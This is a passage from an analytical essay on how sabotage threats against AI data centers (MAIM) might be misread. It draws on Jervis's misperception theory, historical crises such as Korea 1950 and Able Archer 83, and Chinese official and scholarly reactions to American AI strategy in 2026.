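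Career pressure can make the problem worse. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals about China and surveyed nearly 500. The professionals' views varied more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many described "groupthink" or "hawkflation," and about a quarter reported professional pressure. An analyst who thinks that Beijing sincerely fears an American threat may keep quiet if saying so sounds like taking Beijing's side. His superiors would then conclude that no one objected.

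Leaders also have to address their own voters. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kai Quek and his co-authors tested phrases that made the Chinese public feel their country was winning the trade war with the United States, which made it politically easier for Beijing to back down. When the United States used the same phrases, they could undermine Beijing's efforts to de-escalate, even if the United States was the one retreating. American officials may know that a boast was meant for voters at home and think no more about it, but Chinese listeners do not know this.

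### Threats to a rival that expects deceit

The experiments don't test leaders threatening an adversary who expects them to lie, which is the situation that matters most for sabotage threats. The students negotiating over the seaport could mostly believe what the others said they wanted. A rival government will discount even a true statement of purpose, which should make the sender's real aims harder to read. If leaders are still as confident of being understood as the students were, they will overestimate how visible their aims are by more than the participants in any of these studies did.

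But a sender who knows that its rival distrusts it may lower its expectations too, as Hendrycks and Khoja did when they wrote that Russia would not believe American promises about superintelligence. People adjusted too little when they had to allow only for their own inside knowledge, but nobody has established whether they also adjust too little for an enemy's suspicion. The bias could be smaller between adversaries than between classmates.

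It is also harder to test whether governments overrate how visible their aims are. Each student's preferences were written on a sheet of paper, so the researchers knew the right answer. A government that threatens a rival's data centers may be acting partly from fear and partly from a hope of staying ahead, and its own officials may disagree about how much each motive matters. If the rival sees only the ambition, it has partly misread the threat, but a government that expects the rival to see only the fear has also misread its own motives.

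Researchers could get closer with a crisis simulation. Teams of former officials from both countries would privately record why they had made each threat and how likely they thought the other team was to see it as defensive. The other team would record how it actually saw the threat. A third group, told the reasons but not taking part, would also estimate how likely the other team was to see the threat as defensive. This would apply the 2003 method to people with relevant experience and a real history of mistrust, though their countries would not be in danger.

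## What past threats show about senders and receivers

Although no government has filled in the forms that such a simulation would use, officials in a few past crises left enough evidence about their own purposes, and about what they thought the other side believed, for a rough comparison. The American advance through North Korea in 1950 is an especially useful case because Washington received a report of what Beijing believed about American motives while there was still time to stop.

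### The advance toward the Yalu

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. By late September the North Koreans were retreating toward the 38th parallel, the prewar dividing line between the two states, and the Americans had to decide whether to follow them across it. President Harry Truman's administration wanted to destroy the North Korean army and reunite the country, but it did not intend to invade China, which borders North Korea.

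On September 29, Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, passed on a report from K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing. Panikkar said Chinese leaders were convinced that American forces entering North Korea would go on to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader they had driven out the year before. The report was easy to doubt because it had come through Indian and British officials, but a Dutch diplomat had told Kirk's embassy much the same about the mood in Beijing.

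China attached an unusually clear condition to its own threat. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, said publicly that China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour," as China Mail's *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950) reported. On October 3 he called in Panikkar and warned him privately. Two days later Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American diplomats that China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. American troops crossed within days. The summary attached to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), which comes from a Chinese collection of Zhou's papers, says Zhou warned that China would "take charge of the issue." That is vaguer, so Washington may have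 received a blunter threat than the one Zhou made.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself because, as Jervis reported in 1988, he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was not a threat to them. His view matches Hypothesis 12 almost word for word. Other Americans were less sure, or were confident for different reasons. In his telegram, Webb asked for any information on whether China meant to intervene, which suggests that the State Department did not regard the question as closed. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, met Truman on Wake Island on October 15 and assured him that the Chinese would not attack, according to Teaching American History's *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur*. But MacArthur based his confidence on Chinese weakness rather than on an assumption that China felt safe.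 He predicted a slaughter if the Chinese army tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital.

By then the Politburo had unanimously agreed to send troops, Mao (1950) reported on October 13 in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*. He wrote that they could begin by attacking the "puppet" South Korean units. About 80,000 troops crossed the Yalu between October 14 and November 1, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of a US Army history. More than two-thirds of them had been in Manchuria, near the border, since July. They could have been there as a precaution or because China already expected to fight.

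The Americans made some effort to limit the alarm. Under the plan described in another chapter on Korean War Online, MacArthur let troops of all nationalities advance to within 40 miles of Manchuria but reserved the ground beyond for South Koreans. Zhou had also distinguished between Korean and American troops, but he drew the line at the 38th parallel.

On November 15 Acheson promised to protect Chinese interests along the border, including hydroelectric power. "Everything possible must be done to reassure them that we have no ulterior designs," he said, according to The Hongkong Telegraph's *No Military Threats to China* (1950). He evidently no longer thought the Chinese took American intentions to be harmless. But an American government planning to invade China would have said the same, and American troops were still moving north.

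General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, suggested a more substantial gesture, according to minutes held by the Truman Library. MacArthur would announce that he would stop on the high ground overlooking the Yalu and hold it with South Korean troops. But Collins wanted the announcement to come after the next attack was "well launched" and succeeding, so the Chinese would have learned where MacArthur meant to stop only when his forces were almost there.

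China attacked in force in late November. On November 28 the State Department (1950) called the offensive "an openly aggressive move" and asked that the British foreign secretary be told that American purposes in Korea "remain the same." Jervis explained that American leaders believed China had no reason to be alarmed, so they attributed its intervention to unremitting hostility. Both steps of this error are visible in the State Department's message.

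The US Army history on Korean War Online attributes much of the surprise to UN leaders' tendency to discount clear warnings that Chinese forces stood between them and the border, though it acknowledges that the intelligence was inconsistent. MacArthur said afterwards that Washington should have told him if a nation was about to go to war. Officials in Washington said that Chinese intentions had been too unclear to judge.

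Korea is strong evidence that a sender can be wrong about how it looks to a rival, but weaker evidence that this mistake caused the wider war. In his 2001 article on the Cold War, Jervis attributed Mao's intervention to the belief that American troops north of the parallel would menace China. If that was Mao's only motive, halting them at the parallel would probably have kept China out. But the historian Chen Jian argued in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao also had revolutionary aims, at home and in Asia, that a safe border would not have satisfied. Zhou's offer to stay out if only South Koreans crossed is some evidence against Chen's view, though Zhou may have been stalling.

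India's later experience suggests why the Americans found Beijing's fear so hard to believe. Jervis noted that the Indian government understood the Chinese point of view in 1950, but that when China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders saw the attack as unprovoked and concluded that cooperation was no longer possible. The Indians could understand China more easily when it was not reacting to their own conduct.

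By 1953 American intelligence analysts had thought harder about how a threat might look from the other side. Asked how China and the Soviet Union would respond to military pressure for an armistice in Korea, they judged that the Communist governments would probably give way if they faced a clear choice beforehand between concessions and the destruction of Manchuria's industry. But the analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to make that choice clear before the attacks began, and that afterward Communist prestige would be at stake and concessions would be harder to make.

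### The war scare of 1983

Ronald Reagan admitted to a mistake very close to the one in Hypothesis 12. In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), he wrote that his first three years as president had taught him that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans." This surprised him because he had always felt that his country's deeds made its good intentions clear to anyone.

Soviet leaders had seen other Western actions. In 1983 Reagan called their country an "evil empire," announced a program to build defenses against nuclear missiles, and prepared to station new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Under an operation known as RYaN, the KGB had already told its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Then in November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release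 of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, told them that leaders in Moscow were frightened.

NATO had no intention of attacking, and little American thinking at the time allowed for the possibility of frightening Moscow by accident. Jervis quoted an argument by Richard Perle, who later became an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, that if Americans are unsure what the Soviets want, they should build up their arms, because they will need the weapons if the Soviets are aggressive and will only have wasted money if they are not. (Perle was describing the views of a senator he then worked for, but Jervis thought Perle shared them.) The argument leaves out how a peaceful but nervous Soviet government might react to the buildup.

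Scholars still dispute what Soviet leaders believed that November. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized that conclusion and warned that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger." The historian Simon Miles disagreed with the board in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using records from the former Eastern bloc, he argued that Soviet leaders did not take the exercise for the start of an attack and that RYaN was still under development in 1983.

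Miles's serious case makes the more dramatic accounts of a world on the brink of war hard to accept without better Soviet evidence. But it does not show that Reagan's original assumption was right. Soviet officials could have been confident that NATO would not attack that week and still have seen the United States as a dangerous country that might attack one day. Reagan was surprised by this wider fear.

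Spies may have helped to keep it in check. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany inside NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was being prepared. Jervis had suggested that Soviet penetration of the American embassy in Moscow might not be entirely harmful, since both countries could gain if Moscow had convincing evidence that American motives were defensive. He took the general idea from a historian of the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, who thought that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of the British cabinet. But a government that knew its rival was reading its telegrams could write them to deceive, so Rupp's reports were useful only because NATO did not know about him.

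Learning that Moscow was afraid did affect Reagan. On November 18 he wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. He had been interested in talks before the exercise, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the scare.

According to Yarhi-Milo, who studied how Reagan and other leaders judged their adversaries, Reagan regarded Soviet intentions as expansionist until the middle of 1987. He could also believe, without contradiction, that Moscow was frightened.

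### Resolve that Berlin and Tokyo could not see

Before the Second World War, Britain and the United States overestimated how clearly Germany and Japan could see their resolve. Hitler and the Japanese leaders expected only a limited war. In Jervis's view, the British and American governments tried to show that they would fight if pushed too far, but they also needed to show that they would keep fighting after losing the first battles.

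The British argued in the 1930s about what would impress Hitler. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defense, thought Britain's economic stability was itself a deterrent, and preserving it meant holding down military spending. Churchill wanted an immense army. Jervis complained that neither side tried as hard as it could have to find out how Hitler saw the matter. Churchill came close to the right message in 1938, when he told a German diplomat that a war would be fought "to the bitter end" and that one should consider where everyone would be in its fourth year.

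Jervis suggested that Chamberlain could have explained more fully why he had abandoned appeasement and why Britain could not let any power dominate the continent, however bleak the military situation. Jervis also suggested that Roosevelt could have pointed out that Americans tended to swing from isolation to unlimited war. To see the need for such explanations, both men would have had to accept that their countries' past conduct might look like a readiness to sacrifice friends and settle for less than honorable terms.

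Hitler had some reason to doubt Britain's resolve. As France was falling in 1940, the British cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany. If the cabinet was unsure then what it would do, it could hardly have made its resolve clear to Berlin a year earlier.

Jervis doubted that better perception would have prevented war with Germany, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier, when the military balance favored them. Hitler, if he had understood them, might have found a way to fight on better terms, which would have been worse for everyone else.

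The Japanese might have attacked even if they had judged American resolve correctly, because they thought giving up China meant giving up national survival. They had taken a similar gamble in 1904, when they attacked Russia even though their army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and their navy expected to lose half its forces.

Correcting for Hypothesis 12 by assuming that a hostile rival must be frightened can also lead to mistakes. Jervis named two rare cases of governments that made this assumption. In the 1930s, many British officials believed that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war, Israeli officials believed that Egypt was afraid of being attacked. Both governments drew partly on lessons from their previous wars. But Hitler wanted conquest, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

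### Conflicts that understanding might not have ended

If mutual fear had been the main cause of the Cold War, the archives should show two governments that regretted the conflict, wanted mainly to keep what they had, and held back from a settlement because each expected the other to exploit it. Jervis looked for this pattern in his 2001 article and found parts of it, but concluded that the root of the conflict was "a clash of social systems."

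He placed much of the responsibility on Stalin, who probed for gains in Iran and Turkey and was so suspicious that little short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe could have made him feel safe. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Yet he was more cautious than Western leaders supposed. They took the North Korean invasion of 1950 as proof that he would run high risks to expand, but later evidence indicates that he approved it only because he was wrongly convinced that the United States would not resist. A few months later, a misreading of American motives helped to widen the war.

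Stalin's successors were less suspicious, but they did not want to preserve the existing order. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy complained to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union was trying to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States. Khrushchev replied that Communism would triumph because history was moving that way, and asked whether the Americans wanted to build a dam against the development of the human mind. The two men explained themselves at length in person and came away with a fair idea of how far apart they were, but this understanding did not help much.

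An official American statement of 1948 called for reducing Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened other countries. Jervis thought that the motive was essentially defensive but that American efforts to exploit opportunities were "indistinguishable in their effect from expansionism." A Soviet official who believed that Washington wanted to weaken his country was right, even if he misunderstood why.

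In what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, both sides may be willing to give up the chance to expand if they can be made safe, but technology, shifts in power, events they do not control or their own demanding ideas of safety prevent that bargain. The Cold War ended only after the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped treating international politics as a class struggle.

Misunderstanding still did both countries considerable harm. By the early 1950s the outline of a European settlement that both could tolerate existed, but they took almost 25 years to formalize it. From the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides built nuclear weapons mainly because they feared falling behind, and each side tended to believe the other was seeking an advantage it could use for political pressure. The Soviet army in Eastern Europe was organized to attack, so Western leaders had to assume the worst,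 although Jervis saw no reason to think Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950.

Even an attempt to cooperate could sound like a threat. In 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later warned that war might break out there. The two men may have thought they were honoring an agreement to consult the Americans about dangers to peace. The Americans took the statements as threats, and after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October, they accused Moscow of giving no warning.

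Jervis discussed Japan again in *Psychology and Security* and was no more hopeful. Japanese leaders wanted control of raw materials in Asia partly because they expected a war with the West and feared being cut off. This was a real security concern, but even in retrospect Jervis found it hard to think of anything that would have made Japan feel secure, after decades in which Western powers had dominated China and refused to treat Japan as an equal. Even if Western diplomats had recognized that the fear was sincere, they might have had nothing acceptable to offer.

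### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Officials in one government often read the same act differently, although the cases so far treat each receiver as a single mind. For a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn what evidence people used to judge an adversary's long-term aims. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

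Intelligence services judged a rival's intentions mainly from its weapons, because they had spent years learning to count missiles and divisions. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Under Carter and Reagan, American intelligence analysts inferred Soviet aims from the size and quality of Soviet forces. This reasoning could become circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

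Political leaders paid much less attention to the counts of military capabilities. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table in 1978 that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention military capabilities. Leaders looked at what the rival did and gave great weight to their own impressions of the people they had met. Chamberlain came back from seeing Hitler in September 1938 convinced that he was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word."

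Actions that involved risk or sacrifice did not persuade everyone. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 convinced Carter that Moscow was expansionist, partly because he had felt a rapport with Brezhnev at a summit six months earlier and took the invasion as a betrayal. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the motive was mainly defensive and did not change his mind. Gorbachev's concessions later divided the Reagan administration too. By the spring of 1988, after Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts in missiles, begun to leave Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until late 1987, never came to believe this, and intelligence analysts did not accept it in their estimates until the middle of 1989.

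Gestures that required little of Gorbachev also moved Reagan. Reagan had privately given him lists of people who wanted to emigrate, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. He came to call Gorbachev a friend. On the rationalist account, such gestures should have counted for much less than withdrawing an army. Yarhi-Milo concluded that leaders should not expect even a costly signal to be clear to the other side.

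Her findings also challenge realists, since the leaders she studied did not simply assume the worst from a rival's strength. If her findings extend to threats of sabotage, the sabotage tools might alarm a rival's intelligence service while its leaders judge the threat by something else, such as how the last summit went. All three of her cases concern Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, because the records available from the other side were too thin. She also did not try to establish which readings were correct.

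### Quiet successes and disputed motives

The cases in the literature show that rivals sometimes misread defensive threats and how this happens, but not how often, because the cases are drawn from threats that led to serious crises. Suppose, for illustration, that states make 100 defensive threats and rivals misread 10 of them. If half of the misread threats lead to a serious crisis, against one in 20 of the rest, there will be five crises with a misreading and between four and five without. A historian who studied only the crises would find a misreading in more than half of them and might wrongly conclude that rivals usually misread such threats.

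The missing cases are hard to recover because restraint attracts little notice. Jervis observed that American officials drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's signing of the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland. Stalin also passed up an opportunity in Greece. A rival that correctly took a threat as defensive and did nothing would have left historians even less evidence.

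It is also hard to find out what a leader believed. Leaders say things for effect, and some may form a belief only after acting, to fit what they have done. Acheson's public assurances in November 1950 were meant for Beijing, so they are poor evidence of what he privately thought the Chinese believed. His earlier confidence that China felt safe is more useful, because it was a prediction that events could prove wrong. Soviet records are even harder to use. Official analyses of the Western threat were often vague, and Jervis found it hard to tell from them how much, when, or why Soviet leaders feared the West.

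More time and more documents do not always make a state's intentions clear. Britain and France began fighting over North America in 1754, and the clashes grew into the Seven Years' War. Some two centuries later, two historians interpreted the same series of moves differently. Patrice Higonnet argued that neither government wanted the war, and that their efforts to settle a minor dispute had enlarged it by mistake. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side thought it could win with little effort.

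## How Chinese officials and analysts read American AI strategy

The available evidence on how Beijing sees American AI strategy comes from press briefings, articles in the technology press, and essays that Chinese scholars wrote partly for foreigners. The military and intelligence planners who would advise China's leaders about a sabotage threat publish very little, and no Chinese official appears to have assessed MAIM in public. This evidence therefore shows what Chinese officials and analysts say in public, and only indirectly what planners believe.

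In 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople, professors and technology journalists gave quite different impressions of how China sees the United States. Spokespeople say what the government wants foreigners and its own citizens to hear. Professors may write sincerely but leave out what they could not safely publish. Technology journalists write for readers who care more about new models than about the military balance.

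### A friendly technology press

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, covers 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI, including *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described and that most engaged with it seriously. One influential WeChat account called Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, "gentle and elegant," although he is a prominent supporter of chip controls against China and his essay had described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat.

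*Superintelligence Strategy* drew the least attention. Duff found six Chinese articles about it, compared with 13 about *Situational Awareness*, which calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, and more than 20 each about Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and the forecast *AI 2027*. A state-backed think tank also discussed the strategy, but Duff does not name the think tank or report its conclusions.

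Six articles are too few to establish what Chinese commentators think of sabotage threats. But Chinese experts write at length about American strategy when they consider it important. SOAS's *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals* (2026) refers to an apparent "overcapacity" of Chinese analysis of that document. MAIM has received very little attention by comparison.

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. One financial outlet translated almost all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting company's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities." The originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed the rivalry openly, so Duff thinks individual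 writers and editors made most of these cuts without orders from the state. He concludes that China currently has no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI.

He may be right, but a government can assess a foreign strategy privately without telling its newspapers what to say about it. Chinese planners can also read the English originals, including whatever the editors removed. A planner who read *Superintelligence Strategy* itself would learn that some Western experts want to be able to disable Chinese data centers, while someone who knew these essays only from the technology press would learn mainly that such experts are worried about AI.

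State media were much harsher about a second essay that Amodei published in September 2026. He called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Its editorial treated the talk of global safety as cover for containing China. Advocates of MAIM also combine arguments about safety and American advantage, so the newspaper could criticize them in the same way.

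### The Chinese word for deterrence

Translators usually render "deterrence" as *weishe* (威慑), which combines a character for power or awe with one for fear. The Chinese term is broader than the English one. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook that appeared in English in 2005, describes deterrence as a way for a state to dissuade an opponent from doing something or to persuade it to do what the state wants. Schelling would have called the second use compellence.

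Hendrycks and colleagues described MAIM as "a deterrence regime". To an American strategist, this suggests a rival can stay safe by not doing one particular thing. A Chinese reader who reads the term as *weishe* has less reason to assume the demand is so limited, and may expect the threatening state to want concessions too. For much of the Cold War, Chinese officials used the word mainly for what the superpowers did to weaker countries, and often mentioned nuclear blackmail alongside it.

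The translation may matter little, because Chinese strategists who follow American debates know the English distinction between deterrence and compellence. Nobody has tested whether the translation changes how they judge a threat. The broader Chinese word may even describe MAIM more accurately, since a threat against data centers that are already running is partly compellence.

### Chip controls and accusations of hacking

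American officials have often described their controls on chip exports as narrow. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called them "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade." Sullivan plainly knew how Beijing saw the controls, so he was not making the mistake described in Hypothesis 12. But in September 2022 he had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, including advanced chips. A Chinese official who thought the controls were meant to hold China back could cite that statement as evidence.

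The controls also kept changing. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay that opposes the controls, describes how Washington imposed sweeping limits in October 2022, then extended them to more chips, more manufacturing tools and many more Chinese companies. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to satisfy the rules, but the US government restricted it too in April 2025.

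For a sabotage threat to work, the target has to believe that complying will keep it safe. The history of the H20 chip gives Chinese officials a reason to expect Washington to tighten a limit after they have adjusted to it. But Washington has sometimes loosened limits too. By November 2026, Chinese buyers with licenses could get the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20.

That month the US Commerce Department announced another restriction, requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil and citing a high risk of illegal diversion to China. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the stated aim was to keep sensitive technology away from restricted countries and entities. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule economic coercion and said it went against understandings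 the two governments had reached. It came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Chinese ministries had used similar language all year. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that in July the commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" for threatening to punish Chinese companies over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The ministry was still objecting in October, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), another spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of defining national security too broadly. None of the speakers conceded in these remarks that American fears might be sincere.

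Chinese officials have reason to talk this way whatever they privately think, since accusing Washington of bullying might win sympathy abroad. Chinese companies' purchases may be better evidence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that they had ordered few H200 chips while China tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Companies might order few chips because they expect Washington to cut off supplies again, or simply because their government wants to support Chinese chipmakers.

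Beijing has also accused the United States of breaking into Chinese networks, which is usually the first step in sabotage. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the center that keeps China's official time. The ministry warned that an attack on the center could disrupt communications, finance and electricity.

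Chinese agencies may have exaggerated these charges, some of which followed American charges against China. But an official who believes them already thinks American spies have spent years inside Chinese networks. If a data center then failed, he would probably see the failure as part of the same campaign. The American explanation, that a dangerous new kind of AI project had forced Washington to act, would reach him late and sound like an excuse.

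### What Chinese scholars write

The fullest recent statement by Chinese analysts is *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from a think tank at Tsinghua University. The think tank does commissioned research for Chinese ministries and has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Its researchers know the American arguments well. They wrote in English, shortly after the two governments agreed to resume official talks, which gave them good reason to sound constructive.

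Xiao Qian, the think tank's deputy director, complained that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She shared several American worries about AI, including loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objected to treating every question about AI as part of a contest with China.

Xiao also warned that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. If Beijing knew that Washington was prepared to sabotage Chinese data centers covertly, Chinese officials would have to consider American sabotage as a possible cause whenever an important training run failed. Dong Ting, writing about disinformation in the same collection, observed that where trust is low, "anything still unclear gets sorted into the worst-case interpretation by default."

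Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compared American and Chinese approaches to AGI and called both rational. He thought that Washington was concentrating resources on the most advanced models and using export controls to stay a generation ahead. China, he wrote, was spreading AI through its economy, and its strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. If Lu's description is right, an American threat against self-improving AI would concern something that Chinese planning documents barely discuss, and Beijing could easily suspect that the real target was Chinese industry.

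The most interesting essay for Jervis's argument is one on military AI by Qi Haotian of Peking University. Qi described a familiar spiral in which each country sees the other's deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up. But he denied that this was "simply a 'security dilemma,'" because both countries hope AI will change the status quo in their favor, not merely preserve it. Jervis reached a similar conclusion about the Cold War. If Qi is right, a Chinese planner who understood American fears perfectly would still have much to worry about.

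Qi also feared that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which might tempt the weaker side to use them before it lost them. MAIM's advocates expect a superintelligence to provoke a similar fear. But Qi cited American rules on autonomous weapons as real restraint, and thought they were compatible in spirit with China's own position.

Chinese planners may interpret American intentions less charitably than Chinese scholars do. The SOAS article on the American security strategy found that Chinese experts close to the trade and diplomatic agencies looked for possible deals, while those in military or security institutions paid more attention to alliances, military deployments and technology controls. University scholars often fell between the two groups, and their work is the easiest for foreigners to read.

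### Signs of interest in cooperation

On July 17, 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this speech along with similar Chinese statements from several years. In one, from January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino," a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI favors international limits on AI and chose statements that support its case, but senior Chinese officials have repeatedly raised the risks of AI.

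A Chinese leader who fears losing control of AI should find it easier to believe that Americans fear it too. That would make MAIM's claim that a reckless project endangers everyone more credible to him. But specialists disagree about what Xi meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubted that it meant Chinese leaders shared the worries of the international AI safety community, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and thought it might be strategic or opportunistic.

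In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A Chinese official called the talks an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing was accusing Washington of hegemony and seeking talks with it in the same months, and the commerce ministry did both in its July statement. The two positions are consistent, because a government that distrusts a rival has more reason to want a way to contact it in a crisis.

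*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that, in announcing the agreement, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue." The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to the term.

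This vocabulary is awkward for anyone planning a sabotage threat. The threat in MAIM depends on a rival being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. If an American official now warned China against building "super intelligence," the warning could seem to cover the entire Chinese AI industry. The title of the November chip rule already used the phrase this broadly, referring to remote access to "American super intelligence technology."

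### When a hostile reading is partly right

A Chinese official who concluded that the United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI would be right. Trump said in July that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins," ABC News reported. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

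Some of this language is for American voters, and some of it expresses fear. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump argued that winning would help manage AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Both men described superiority as a form of safety, as the British did with their navy before 1914.

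The hostile reading of American strategy becomes less certain as its claims get stronger. The weakest claim is that Washington wants to lead in AI, which American officials have openly declared. A stronger claim is that it would attack Chinese data centers in order to lead, and the strongest is that it would do so even if China complied with its demands. Nothing officials have said in public establishes the two stronger claims, and some of their conduct counts against the strongest. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Bessent also said that the United States did not want to separate the two economies.

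Only the third belief would make a sabotage threat fail. But talk of dominance makes that belief harder to reject, because a country that wants unchallenged dominance would have reason to make more demands after its first was met.

Even friendly gestures can give a rival grounds for suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued talks on AI safety partly because the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The officials presumably wanted to convince skeptical Americans that the talks were worthwhile, but a Chinese security official reading the same article would see a reason to disclose as little as possible in them.

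### American estimates of what China would believe

With so little direct evidence, Western analysts tend to work out what China ought to believe and assume that it does. Oscar Delaney did this unusually openly in the review published by IAPS by putting numbers on three claims. He thought there was about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did so, he thought there was a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

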